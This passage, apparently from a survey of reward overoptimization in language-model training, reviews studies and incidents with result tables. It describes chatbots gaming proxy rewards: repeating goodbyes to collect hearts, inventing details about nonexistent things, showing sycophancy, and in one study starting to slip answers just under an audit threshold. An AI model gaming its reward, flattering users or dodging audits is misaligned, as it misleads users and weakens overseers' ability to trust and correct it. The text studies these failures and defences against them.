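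Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests, but Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. As at Thumbtack, this correlation is across users and doesn't show which answers bring people back.

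In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The 95% interval for the smaller increase in hearts runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. This calculation treats prompts as independent, although one user may send many, so the increase could be due to chance. The larger increase is much less likely to be. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, not from users.

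In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use hearts to end a chat. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes were the most obvious symptom, but they explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If they doubled the chance of a heart, as in the training data, a rise of 2.1 percentage points in their share would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Han and colleagues think a more cheerful tone was the main cause of the rest. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

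The reward model still ranked the three versions correctly by hearts, but hearts did not track helpfulness. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with thumbs ratings.

Han and colleagues responded by lowering the weight, the same kind of adjustment as tuning HyPeR's $\gamma$. At a weight of 0.1, the repeated goodbyes disappeared and helpfulness fell by 4% instead of 16%. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this.

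### What training learns to exploit

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, examined which flaws in a reward model a policy exploits. They trained Qwen and Llama models with one to two billion parameters against small reward models from the same families. Two larger reward models supplied the gold reward. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the surrogate gains, measured in standard deviations, had no matching gain in gold reward.

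Neither small reward model checked facts, but their preferences differed. The Qwen reward model favoured confident details, while the Llama one favoured a show of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions, and also asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. These are the results for the Qwen policy:

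| | Facts correct | Facts left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Trained on the Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Trained on the Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |

Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common after training as before. Before training, the policies often agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, and the small reward models scored such answers about the same as others, although the answers' gold scores were much lower. Ratings that merely failed to penalise flattery might likewise have left GPT-4o about as sycophantic as it was, whereas ratings that favoured flattery would have made it more sycophantic. That fits OpenAI's suspicion, but results from models this small are weak evidence about GPT-4o.

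### Keeping the policy near its starting point

In Wang and colleagues' main runs, which used a KL penalty, the gold reward levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They credit the penalty for this. Laidlaw and colleagues tested such limits directly on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using a small reward model as the surrogate and a much larger one as the target:

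| | Target reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
| Trained with no limit | 9.16 |
| Best KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Best chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

The penalties prevented a collapse but allowed only a small improvement. The chi-squared penalty was more reliable. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's answers to the starting policy's in 52% to 54% of comparisons in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the figure was as low as 12% in one run. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as about 7 in the average that defines the KL divergence but as 999 in the one that defines chi-squared, so the chi-squared penalty penalizes answers that used to be rare much more heavily. As in the robot experiments, the researchers needed the target reward to choose the strength of each penalty.

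Limiting how much each answer can change may not be enough in a long conversation, where small changes can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues found this in a simulation of diabetes treatment, using a surrogate that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Limiting the change in each dosing decision did no better than the starting policy, while limiting the change in how often each combination of patient condition and dose occurred cut the health risk by about a third. OpenAI similarly said in its earlier account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

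### New ratings and audits

A developer can also collect new ratings as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add $\eta\,d\log k$ to the gold gain if the curve had the same shape in every round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model overrated apologies and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model using the policy's internal states.

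After this failure, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither of its accounts of the failure includes a measurement of the effect of these changes.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of auditing some answers during training. Each audit replaced an answer's surrogate score with the gold reward, minus a fine if the surrogate had overrated the answer by more than a set amount. They kept the expected fine constant, so auditing ten times as often meant fines a tenth as large. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with heavy fines did barely better than no audits.

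The result may be due to the number of target rewards rather than the certainty of a fine. Each audit supplies a target reward, so a policy audited at 20% learns from ten times as many as one audited at 2%. Random audits worked as well, per audit, as audits aimed at suspicious answers. With the aimed audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits.
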